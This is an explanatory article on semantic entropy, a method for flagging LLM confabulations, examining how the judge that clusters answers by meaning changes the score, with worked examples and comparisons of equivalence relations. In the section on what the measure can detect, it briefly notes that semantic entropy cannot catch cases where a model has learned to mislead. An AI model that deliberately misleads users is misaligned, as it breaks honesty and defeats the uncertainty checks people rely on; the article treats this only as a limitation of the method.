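# How semantic entropy depends on the judge that decides which answers mean the same

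## What semantic entropy is and where the judge enters

Semantic entropy measures how much a large language model's answers to one question vary in meaning. A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, picking each piece partly at random according to probabilities it computes, so it can give different answers to the same question on different runs. To compute semantic entropy, a researcher collects several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates how the answers are spread across the groups. The value is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it increases with the number of meanings and with how evenly the answers are divided among them.

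Sorting the answers requires a judge to decide whether two of them mean the same. The judge is usually a second language model, separate from the answering model whose uncertainty is being measured.

Semantic entropy comes from a research group at the University of Oxford. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published a revised version in *Nature*, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Both papers tested models that have long been overtaken, such as OPT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4, and other researchers have since reworked almost every part of the procedure. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), calls semantic entropy "the foundational work" and lists dozens of other methods that work at the level of meaning. The original method is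 still available as a ready-made tool in the software library presented in *probly* (2026).

### Why entropy over strings comes out too high

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a question x, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token, then to every possible second token given the first, and so on. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole answer s:

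p(s|x) = p(s₁|x) · p(s₂|s₁, x) · p(s₃|s₁, s₂, x) · …

Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution as a single number. For the possible answers s to a prompt x, it is −Σ p(s|x) log p(s|x), summed over all s. It is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when many answers are about equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The model assigns a separate probability to every string, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" count as three different outcomes, just as "Paris", "Rome" and "London" would. A model that would never name any other city can therefore have high entropy because it can word the same answer in several ways. Kuhn and colleagues contrast this with image classification, where the outcomes exclude one another, whereas sentences often overlap in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language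 models using semantic entropy*, a blog post accompanying the *Nature* paper, Oxford's OATML group distinguishes between having many ways to say the same thing and having many things to say. Entropy over strings adds the two together, but only the second matters to someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

### The three steps

The researcher first samples several answers by asking the model the same question repeatedly, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how often the model picks tokens other than the most likely one.

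Second, group. The judge compares answers, and those with the same meaning go into one cluster.

Third, compute. The probability of a cluster c is the sum of the probabilities of the strings in it:

p(c|x) = Σ p(s|x), over the strings s in c

Semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy formula with clusters in place of strings:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x), over the clusters c

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" and three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. In one scenario the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London". In the other, they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", and the first two share a cluster.

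| | Clusters and their probabilities | Terms of the sum | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three differ in meaning | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 | 0.94 |
| First two merged | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.33 |

The entropy over strings is 0.94 in both scenarios, since the three probabilities are identical. The change in grouping alone removed about two thirds of the measured uncertainty. If a different judge fails to match "Paris" with "It's Paris" in the second set of answers, the semantic entropy goes back up to 0.94, although the answering model's output is unchanged.

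Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so researchers estimate the cluster probabilities from the sample, usually in one of two ways.

The weighted version uses the probabilities that the answering model assigned to its own answers. Suppose the sampled strings in three clusters have total probabilities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.06. These add up to only 0.60 because the model could have given many other answers. Dividing each by 0.60 gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which go into the formula. Farquhar and colleagues also adjust for length, because the probability of a long answer is a product of more numbers below one and so tends to be low whatever the content. They replace the sum of an answer's log-probabilities with the average per token, a correction that they say has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. Dividing by the total is a change from 2023, when Kuhn and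 colleagues took a plain average of log-probabilities. According to OATML, the newer estimator gives much better results.

The discrete version estimates each cluster's probability from its share of the answers, so it needs only their text and not the model's probabilities. If five of ten answers fall in one cluster, four in another and one in a third, the cluster probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues devised this version for GPT-4, whose output probabilities were not available at the time, and found that it performed about as well as the weighted one. With ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0, when they all share a cluster, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when each has its own. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which uses the discrete version, divides the entropy by the maximum for the sample size so that scores from samples of different sizes are comparable.

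Counting is known to give estimates that are too low, because a meaning that the model would sometimes express adds nothing to the total if it is missing from the sample. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the discrete estimate at various sample sizes with the weighted estimate from 100 answers, and found that the discrete estimate is too low on average at the usual sample size of ten. They borrow a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Such a correction can allow for meanings missing from the sample, but it starts from the clusters the judge has already made, so it cannot show whether the judge counted one meaning as two.

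### How the judge makes the clusters

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) gives the cleanest definition of semantic entropy. It partitions all the replies a model could make to a given prompt by meaning, so that each reply belongs to exactly one group. A function assigns each reply to its group, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the group that a random reply lands in. Ciosek and colleagues remark that this function usually consists of calls to an "entailment oracle", but they reasonably don't examine it further, because their aim is to estimate the entropy from fewer samples. Their definition therefore leaves every judgment about which answers mean the same to that one function.

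Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They introduce a "placeholder" relation, E, which holds between any two sentences that mean the same thing, and they require it to be an equivalence relation. This means E must be reflexive (every sentence means the same as itself), symmetric (if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A), and transitive (if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C). The formula needs an equivalence relation because such a relation divides a set into groups that don't overlap.

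A footnote adds that theories of meaning are contested. It says that many of the difficulties can be set aside for a specific model and use, but that comparing very different models or contexts requires care. The 2024 paper keeps this caution but drops the word "placeholder".

Kuhn and colleagues then use a test of entailment as a stand-in for sameness of meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" entail each other. Their rule, strict mutual entailment, counts two answers as meaning the same only if each entails the other.

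They apply the rule with an entailment classifier, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Their classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than most of the models whose answers it compares. It checks each pair in both directions. It is also given the question with each answer, because "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." To save time, the clustering procedure compares a new answer with just one member of each existing cluster, which is safe only if the classifier's judgments are transitive.

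For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues switched the judge to GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model. They gave it the question and two answers and asked whether the first answer entails the second. For paragraph-length biographies, they went back to DeBERTa with a looser rule. They also used language models to break each biography into separate factual claims and, for each claim, write questions it could answer. The answering model then gave new answers to those questions, and the judge compared them with the original claim.

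So the method never specified a particular judge. Both papers say that any entailment classifier could do the job, and the result is called "semantic entropy" whichever one is used. Liang and colleagues classify uncertainty measures by where in a model's computation each is taken, and they observe that the relation of sameness is the only structure in their scheme that comes from outside the model. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) divides every method in this family into two parts. The judge is an operator that compares answers in pairs, and the aggregator is a formula that combines the judge's results into a single score. According to the paper, most research has gone into the aggregator, while the judge has been taken from existing components built for other tasks.

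### What the measure can detect

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the correct protein variant (KRAS G12C) on one run and a different variant (G12D) on the next. When semantic entropy is high for a question like this, a system can decline to answer, warn the user or look up the answer.

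The usual test of such a flag is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect flag has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings, so grouping answers by meaning helped considerably. The number of clusters alone also helps predict errors. In the 2023 experiments on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten sampled answers fell into 3.89 clusters on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. The cluster count reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic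 entropy.

Semantic entropy cannot flag an error that the model repeats. If all ten answers make the same false claim, an accurate judge puts them in one cluster, and the entropy is zero. Both Oxford papers acknowledge limits of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model has learned to mislead.

These cases are not rare. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, found that in some datasets, when every sampled answer to a question fell into a single cluster, the answers were wrong nearly half the time. Semantic entropy is zero for every such question, so its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.60 on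 four fairly small models, not much better than guessing. They attribute this to models firmly asserting the misconceptions they have absorbed, so that the output reflects what a model believes rather than whether the belief is correct.

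## How regrouping the answers changes the entropy

Once a researcher has collected the answers, the judge can change the semantic entropy only by changing the clusters. The calculation that gives the size of the change is the same whether or not the clusters are correct.

It also applies to both the weighted and the discrete versions because, as Hoche and colleagues explain, both take the entropy of the same partition. McCabe and colleagues compared the two versions' cluster probabilities on five models and found them nearly identical on average. The examples below use the discrete version, which only counts answers.

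### The chain rule

Suppose one partition is finer than another, so that it only splits the other's clusters. Their entropies then obey the chain rule:

H(fine) = H(coarse) + Σ p(c) · H(fine within c), summed over the coarse clusters c

H(fine within c) is the entropy of the finer clusters inside c, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Because it is multiplied by p(c), a split in a high-probability cluster adds more entropy than the same split in a low-probability one.

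The rule holds because logarithms turn products into sums. Information theorists call −log p the surprise of an outcome with probability p, and entropy is the average surprise. Suppose a fine cluster with probability 0.3 lies inside a coarse cluster with probability 0.9. The fine cluster makes up one third of the coarse one, so its probability is 0.9 × 1/3. Its surprise (1.204) is therefore the surprise of the coarse cluster (0.105) plus the surprise of landing in the fine cluster given the coarse one (1.099). Averaging over all the answers gives the chain rule. *Entropies associated with orbits of finite groups* (2025) states it in this form for coarse-graining, the general name for mapping many outcomes onto fewer.

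In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) call the drop in entropy from a merge the information loss. They prove that any measure of loss equals this drop, up to a constant factor, if it adds up over successive merges, averages over separate cases according to their probability, and varies continuously with the probabilities.

Entropy is never negative, so the last term of the chain rule can't be negative either. Splitting a cluster therefore never lowers the entropy, and merging clusters never raises it. Baez and colleagues point out that a merge can leave the entropy unchanged if one of the merged outcomes has probability zero. In the discrete version, every cluster contains at least one answer, so every merge lowers the entropy.

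The rule also limits the entropy of ten answers to between 0 and ln 10 (2.30). Every grouping is made by merging distinct strings, so its entropy is at most the entropy over those strings, which is ln 10 when all ten differ. Merging all the answers into one group lowers it to 0. Ten differently worded answers can be grouped in 115,975 ways, including keeping them all separate and merging them all.

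### Ten answers about the Berlin Wall

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" ten times. It answers "9 November 1989" four times, "November 1989" three times, "1989" twice and "1990" once. The semantic entropy depends on how much detail two answers must share for the judge to treat them as equivalent.

| What the judge counts as the same | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy |
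|---|---|---|
| Only answers with exactly the same content | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Also the full date and "November 1989" | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| Any answers that give the same year | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Everything | 10 | 0 |

Entropy is 0.95 higher when the answers are grouped by exact content than when they are grouped by year, and the chain rule explains the whole difference. The year grouping has a cluster of nine answers, which the exact grouping splits into clusters of four, three and two. The entropy of that split is 1.06, and the cluster holds 0.9 of the probability, so the split adds 0.9 × 1.06 = 0.95. The "1990" cluster adds nothing because it has only one answer and can't be split.

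Farquhar and colleagues report a real case of this kind. When they asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". Their judge put the full dates and the bare year in separate clusters, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged a confabulation, while entropy over strings did not. They attribute the error to overly sensitive clustering, but note that the difference between a full date and a year would matter in some contexts.

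### How two questions can change places

Regrouping the answers matters because it doesn't change every question's entropy in the same way. In a second invented example, the model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney" seven times and "Canberra" three times. These answers conflict, so any sensible judge keeps them apart, and the entropy is 0.61 under all the groupings above except the last.

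When the judge groups answers by year, the Berlin question has an entropy of 0.33 and looks less uncertain than the Australian question. Grouping by exact content raises the Berlin question's entropy by 0.95, to 1.28, because its answers vary in detail. The Australian question's entropy doesn't change, so the Berlin question now looks more uncertain.

This matters for the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the entropies. Suppose one answer is "9 November 1989", which is right, and another is "Sydney", which is wrong. Grouping by year gives the wrong answer the higher entropy, so the measure ranks the pair correctly. Grouping by exact content gives the right answer the higher entropy, which reverses the pair. A test with 100 right and 100 wrong answers has 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so one reversal lowers the AUROC by 0.0001. But if regrouping moves the entropy of one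 right answer from below those of all 100 wrong answers to above them, it reverses 100 pairs and lowers the AUROC by 0.01. A reversal between two right answers, or between two wrong ones, has no effect.

A change that keeps the questions in the same order when ranked by entropy leaves the AUROC the same. Switching from natural to base-2 logarithms does this, because it multiplies every entropy by 1.44. A judge that split every cluster into two equal halves would also keep the order, because by the chain rule it would add ln 2, or 0.69, to each entropy. The AUROC would therefore be the same even if the original clusters were all correct and this judge had split every one of them wrongly.

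The extra 0.69 matters if a system uses a fixed cut-off. If the system declines to answer whenever the entropy exceeds 1, raising the Australian question's entropy from 0.61 to 1.30 means the system no longer answers it. Two judges with the same AUROC can therefore need quite different cut-offs.

### The cost of a single mistake

With only ten answers, one clustering mistake can change the entropy substantially. Suppose all ten answers mean the same, but the judge fails to match one of them because of unusual wording. This splits the answers into clusters of nine and one, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. The model would get the same score if one of its ten answers really did have a different meaning.

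If the answers split five to five between two conflicting meanings and the judge merges them, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0, the score of a model whose answers all mean the same thing. One mistaken verdict is enough to cause this if the five answers on each side have identical wording, because a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

By the chain rule, the change in entropy from any such mistake depends on the sizes of the clusters involved, not on how the rest of the sample is grouped. In a sample of ten answers, wrongly splitting one answer from a cluster of two adds 0.14 to the entropy, from a cluster of five 0.25, and from a cluster of ten 0.33. A wrong split of this kind therefore distorts the entropy most when the model is most consistent, which is when the entropy should be lowest. Wrongly merging two clusters lowers the entropy most when both are large and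 equal in size, and never by more than 0.69.

When semantic entropy is used to catch errors, false splits cause it to flag answers that the model gives consistently, while false merges hide disagreements it is meant to detect.

### Groupings that cut across each other

The chain rule compares two groupings only when one is finer than the other. But two judges may each merge answers that the other keeps apart, and then either can give the higher entropy, or they can tie.

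In another invented example, a model answers the question "Where and when was Einstein born?" with "Ulm, 1879" four times, "Ulm, 1880" three times and "Munich, 1879" three times. A judge that compares only the places makes a cluster of seven for Ulm and a cluster of three for Munich. A judge that compares only the years also makes clusters of seven (1879) and three (1880). The entropy is 0.61 in both cases, even though the judges disagree about whether the answers mean the same in 24 of the 45 possible pairs.

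Different groupings can have the same discrete entropy because it depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not on which answers are in them. Ten answers can be grouped in 115,975 ways, but there are only 42 possible combinations of cluster sizes, so the entropy can take at most 42 values.

The variation of information measures how far apart two groupings are. It starts from the combined grouping, which separates any answers that either judge separates, and adds up the information lost when those clusters are merged into each judge's own. In the Einstein example, the combined clusters have sizes four, three and three and an entropy of 1.09. Merging them loses 0.48 for each judge, for a distance of 0.96. When one grouping is finer than the other, the distance is the difference in their entropies. The exact and year groupings of the Berlin answers are therefore 0.95 apart, about the same distance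 as in the Einstein example. When neither grouping is finer, similar entropies are no evidence that two judges have made similar clusters.

### Why small samples hurt fine groupings more

The examples so far have treated the ten answers as everything the model could say. In practice, the sample misses some meanings, so counting tends to give too low an entropy. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) cites work on this bias from as early as 1955 and warns that it can be severe.

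When answers are grouped more finely, a sample is more likely to miss some of the clusters. If a model expresses some meaning 10% of the time, 35% of ten-answer samples will miss it (0.9 to the tenth power). If a stricter judge splits that meaning into two clusters of 5% each, 60% of samples will miss any given one.

In the Berlin example, suppose the model's true probabilities for its four answers are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Averaged over all possible samples of ten, the discrete estimate under the exact grouping is 1.11, which is 0.17 below the true entropy of 1.28. Under the year grouping, it is 0.27, only 0.06 below the true 0.33. Small samples therefore make the gap between the two entropies look smaller than it is, but they can't reverse the order of the estimates, because the chain rule also holds within every sample.

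McCabe and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when this becomes a problem. They assume that the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. With more than four meanings, the rarest is expected to appear less than once in ten answers. Their measurements are consistent with this rule. On HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer, the mean squared error of the ten-answer estimate relative to the 100-answer estimate was between 0.09 and 0.68, depending on the model. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, it was between 1.64 and 2.04. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of meanings may not explain the whole gap.

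Weighting answers by the model's own probabilities does not correct the underestimate, because a meaning missing from the sample has no strings whose probabilities could be added. McCabe and colleagues found that the weighted version of semantic entropy is too low by about as much as the discrete version.

Correcting for unseen meanings can make the entropy estimate worse when the judge is unreliable. One correction that McCabe and colleagues test, by Chao and Shen, uses the number of clusters containing a single answer to estimate how much the sample has missed. A false split can create such a cluster. In the example of the unanimous model with one unmatched answer, the true entropy is 0, but the uncorrected estimate is 0.33 and the correction raises it to 0.53. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that often fails to match equivalent answers can push the final estimate up instead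 of down.

### The 2023 and 2024 formulas

Even with identical clusters, the two Oxford papers would report different numbers. To estimate semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues printed this formula in 2023, where |C| is the number of clusters:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ log p(c|x)

The 2023 formula for semantic entropy averages the surprise of each cluster (the negative natural log of its probability), giving every cluster the same weight. For clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the surprises are 0.105 and 2.303, and their plain average is 1.20. The 2024 formula multiplies each surprise by the cluster's probability before adding them up, which gives the correct entropy of 0.33.

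*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) explains why the formula is a biased estimator, although Kuhn and colleagues describe it as unbiased. The formula includes each cluster once in a plain average, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. A plain average would be correct if each term came from a fresh draw, because a cluster with probability 0.9 would then supply about nine terms in ten. Nine terms of 0.105 and one of 2.303 average 0.33, which is the correct entropy.

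The printed formula doesn't obey the chain rule, and splitting a cluster can lower the result. It gives 2.44 for one cluster at 0.8 and four at 0.05, but 2.30 when the large cluster is split into two of 0.4. It also ranks questions differently. The Berlin question scores 1.51 under the exact grouping and 1.20 under the year grouping, while the Australian question, whose answers truly conflict, scores 0.78. The Australian question now looks less uncertain under both groupings, so the reversal disappears.

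Aichberger and colleagues measured the practical difference on four OPT models with the same DeBERTa judge. Weighting the clusters by probability raised the AUROC by 0.014 to 0.027 on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. The gain was much larger on TruthfulQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.41–0.51 to 0.78–0.90.

The TruthfulQA figures call for some caution. They are far above the 0.55 to 0.60 that Cho and colleagues found on the same dataset with other models, and Aichberger and colleagues judged correctness by word overlap with reference answers. Aichberger and colleagues also departed from the textbook formula by leaving the probabilities inside the logarithm unscaled, because this improved their results. The gains on the other two datasets are smaller but consistent across all four models. Later work has also adopted the weighted sum. For example, *A Tale of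 Two Error Categories* (2026) applies it to cluster probabilities obtained by counting. Values computed with the 2023 formula are not comparable with these later ones, even if the answers and the judge are the same.

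## What it can mean for two answers to mean the same

Researchers have used or proposed at least six relations for deciding which answers mean the same. These relations can produce different clusters even if the judge applies them perfectly, so it helps to compare them before considering the judge's mistakes.

### Mutual entailment, with and without the question

In the simplest definition, two answers mean the same if each, exactly as written, entails the other. McCabe and colleagues call this "strict entailment". *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* uses a rule of this form, which puts two answers in the same cluster if a classifier gives each direction of entailment a probability above 0.5. The formula doesn't include the question.

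For complete sentences, strict mutual entailment is an equivalence relation. Every sentence entails itself, the order of the two sentences doesn't matter, and if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Fragments such as "Paris" are an exception because, strictly speaking, they don't entail anything, not even themselves.

This is why both Oxford papers also show the judge the question. The question can supply words that an answer leaves out, so different phrases can mean the same thing. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. "Secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" normally mean different things, but they are the same answer when the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most, because the question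 already mentions teachers.

How two answers relate also depends on what the question assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry uses the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", which presupposes that there was exactly one. Under that assumption, "Jimmy Carter was the President" and "Gerald Ford was the President" conflict, though both could be true without it.

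Anything that follows from an answer alone still follows from the answer together with the question. Adding the question can therefore merge clusters but never split them, and the relation is still an equivalence relation as long as the question stays the same.

Mutual entailment can separate answers that differ only in detail, even when the question is included with each answer. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" entails "Paris", but "Paris" doesn't entail anything about the Seine, so a harmless remark puts the two answers in different clusters. The same happens with a precise answer and a vague one.

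Real judges don't always follow the rule. The judge that Farquhar and colleagues used separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", but it merged "the industrial sector of construction" with "the heavy industrial sector of construction". Taken literally, only the more specific answer in each pair entails the other.

The two Oxford papers also differ slightly on what mutual entailment shows. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues wrote that two answers mean the same "if and only if" they entail each other. The 2024 paper says "only if", and states that mutual entailment does not always guarantee the same meaning.

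If that is right, a perfect entailment judge might merge answers with different meanings but would never split answers with the same meaning. By the chain rule, the entropy computed from its groupings could be too low but never too high. Yet in the 1998 example, the entropy was too high. The two dates differ in meaning, but the difference probably doesn't matter to the person asking. This suggests that strict sameness of meaning may not be the best relation for detecting errors.

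### When one direction is enough

For their biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, non-defeating entailment, which requires that at least one answer entail the other and that neither contradict the other. They chose it because DeBERTa missed slightly more entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, and a rule that needs entailment in only one direction can still match two answers when DeBERTa misses the other direction.

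This rule matches every pair that mutual entailment matches, except where an answer contradicts itself. It also matches pairs in which one answer adds detail to the other, such as "Paris" and "Paris, which lies on the Seine". It matches "Paris" with "Paris, which lies on the Thames" too, because the false detail doesn't contradict the shorter answer.

By the 2024 paper's standard, two answers mean the same only if each entails the other, so the extra pairs that the looser rule accepts don't mean the same. The looser rule tests whether one answer could be a fuller version of the other. It is not an equivalence relation, because it isn't transitive. For example, "1989" matches both "9 November 1989" and "10 November 1989", which contradict each other.

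### Same truth value

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, introduces a variant called semantic spectral entropy. A language model compares every pair of texts, and a clustering algorithm then groups the texts using the model's verdicts, some of which may be wrong. Liu counts two texts as equivalent if one "is true if and only if" the other is true, and proves that this is an equivalence relation. The relation is transitive, for example, because if A is true exactly when B is, and B exactly when C is, then A is true exactly when C is.

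The proof works, but the definition can be read in two ways. In elementary logic, "A if and only if B" holds whenever A and B are both true or both false, whatever they are about. On this reading there can be only two clusters, one for true answers and one for false ones. The entropy could never exceed ln 2 (0.69), and a model that gave ten different wrong answers would score 0, as if it were perfectly consistent. The judge would also have to know which answers were true, and could then find the errors without the entropy.

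The stronger reading requires the two texts to have the same truth value in every possible situation, not just the actual one. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" are both false, but they count as different because Australia could have chosen either city, and then only one of them would have been true. This reading amounts to mutual entailment, since A entails B if B is true in every situation where A is true.

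Liu clearly intends the stronger reading. Liu describes equivalent texts as "logically equivalent" and later says they "mutually imply one another", and prompts the judge to decide whether text A implies text B and text B implies text A. The test sentences also rule out the weaker reading. They list the hobbies of an imaginary man called John, and there is no fact about whether John likes flying drones, so a judge has no actual truth values to compare.

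The prompt contains the two texts but no question, so in practice Liu's relation is the same as strict mutual entailment between the texts. Liu adds that other uses may call for other relations. For example, a lawyer might group documents that adopt similar legal strategies even if they don't imply each other.

### Giving the same answer to the question

Hoche and colleagues argue that a judge should test for "factual equivalence", meaning that two responses give the same factual answer to the question asked, regardless of what else they contain. "Paris", "Paris, which lies on the Seine" and "Paris, which lies on the Thames" all give the same answer to a question about France's capital.

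This relation needs a definition of "the answer", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no single everyday notion for theories to capture. Groenendijk and Stokhof published an influential theory in 1984 that starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* explains that theories of this type treat a question as an equivalence relation on worlds, in which two worlds belong to the same group if the question has the same true, complete answer in both. For "What is the capital of France?", all the worlds where the capital is Paris form one group, all the worlds where it is Lyon form another, and so on.

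We can then say that two responses give the same answer if they leave the same groups open. "Paris" and "Paris, which lies on the Seine" both leave open only the Paris group. This is an equivalence relation because it compares only the set of groups each response leaves open. It is also coarser than mutual entailment given the question. Two responses that are true in exactly the same worlds must leave the same groups open, but responses can leave the same groups open and still differ on other matters.

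Bulian and colleagues had human raters judge a similar relation. The raters saw a question, a passage, a reference answer and an answer from a question-answering system. They accepted the system's answer if it conveyed at least the same relevant information as the reference and added nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. By this standard, 55% of the answers that didn't exactly match the reference were equivalent to it. One accepted pair gave the same range of sea-level rise in different units, as "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m".

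Bulian and colleagues deliberately made their relation asymmetric. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, the raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" in place of "HIV/AIDS". The reverse replacement would lose relevant information. Asymmetry makes sense for grading, where one answer is the reference, but none of the sampled answers in semantic entropy is a reference. A researcher could restore symmetry by requiring each answer to be an acceptable replacement for the other. The relation would then resemble mutual entailment, but only for information relevant to the question.

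### Closeness of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A judge can count two answers as meaning the same if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Hoche and colleagues set this threshold at 0.5.

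What this relation measures depends on how the embedding model learned to compare texts. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact in each. A general-purpose embedding model gave the original and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91, so a threshold of 0.5 would merge most of these contradictory pairs. Entailment classifiers had the opposite problem, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of short and long correct answers, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital.

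Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model to place two correct answers to a question close together, and a correct answer further from an incorrect one. The model reads the question along with each answer. When they retrained it without the question, the average AUROC of one uncertainty score fell from 0.759 to 0.742, and it fell in all 18 combinations of models and datasets.

Closeness depends on the embedding model and the threshold, so it is not in general finer or coarser than the other relations. It also isn't an equivalence relation, since several small steps can add up to a large distance. A clustering algorithm can still produce non-overlapping groups. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) forms clusters based on how tightly answers lie around a central member and how far apart the clusters are. With a method like this, whether two answers share a cluster can depend on the other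 answers in the sample.

### Hard cases

The table shows which pairs each relation would match if the judge made no mistakes. Every column except the first takes the question into account, and "same truth value" is used in its weaker sense. The table leaves out embeddings because the pairs they match depend on the model and the threshold.

| Question and answers | Mutual entailment, answers only | Mutual entailment with question | Non-defeating entailment | Same truth value | Same answer |
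|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France: "Paris" / "The capital of France is Paris" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capital of France: "Paris" / "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capital of France: "Paris" / "Paris, which lies on the Thames" | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capital of Australia: "Sydney" / "Melbourne" | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Author of *Huckleberry Finn*: "Mark Twain" / "Samuel Clemens" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
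| 7 + 5: "13" / "14" | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Name a river in France: "the Seine" / "the Loire" | No | No | No | Yes | No |

If one statement entails another whenever no possible situation makes the first true and the second false, then, strangely, the wrong answers "13" and "14" to "What is 7 + 5?" entail each other. No possible situation makes "7 + 5 = 13" true, so it entails every statement, including "7 + 5 = 14", which entails it for the same reason. "7 + 5 = 12" and "The square root of 2 is irrational" also entail each other, despite being about different things, because both are true in every possible situation.

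Philosophers call a concept hyperintensional if it distinguishes between contents that are true in the same possible worlds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) entry. Semantic entropy needs such distinctions for mathematics. A perfectly logical judge would put all wrong answers to a sum in one cluster, because they are all false in every possible world, so a model that guessed a different wrong number every time would have an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on mathematical word problems, but their judges were language models, which would presumably treat 13 and 14 as contradictory, as a person would.

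Grouping possible worlds by the true answer still counts "13" and "14" as the same, because 7 + 5 is 12 in every world and both answers rule out the only group. A better solution is to treat a question as a statement with a gap and a range of things that can fill it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories of this sort, in which "Which student called?" has a gap for a student. Two responses then give the same answer if they fill the gap with the same thing. The numbers 13 and 14 are different, so the answers are different, which matches the table.

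Filling the gap also explains why "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" belong together. The answer to the question is a person, and both names refer to the same one, although the answering model may not treat them as interchangeable. In other contexts, the choice of name matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "Mike is Mike" with "Mike is Jack the Ripper". If both are true, they are about the same man, but his neighbours would learn something only from the second.

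The encyclopedia also compares a 40% chance of succeeding with a 60% chance of failing, which differ only in presentation. People are more inclined to expect a good outcome when they hear the first version, but the two are the same answer to "What are my chances?" Semantic entropy therefore requires finer distinctions than logical equivalence provides in arithmetic, but not every distinction that affects what people believe.

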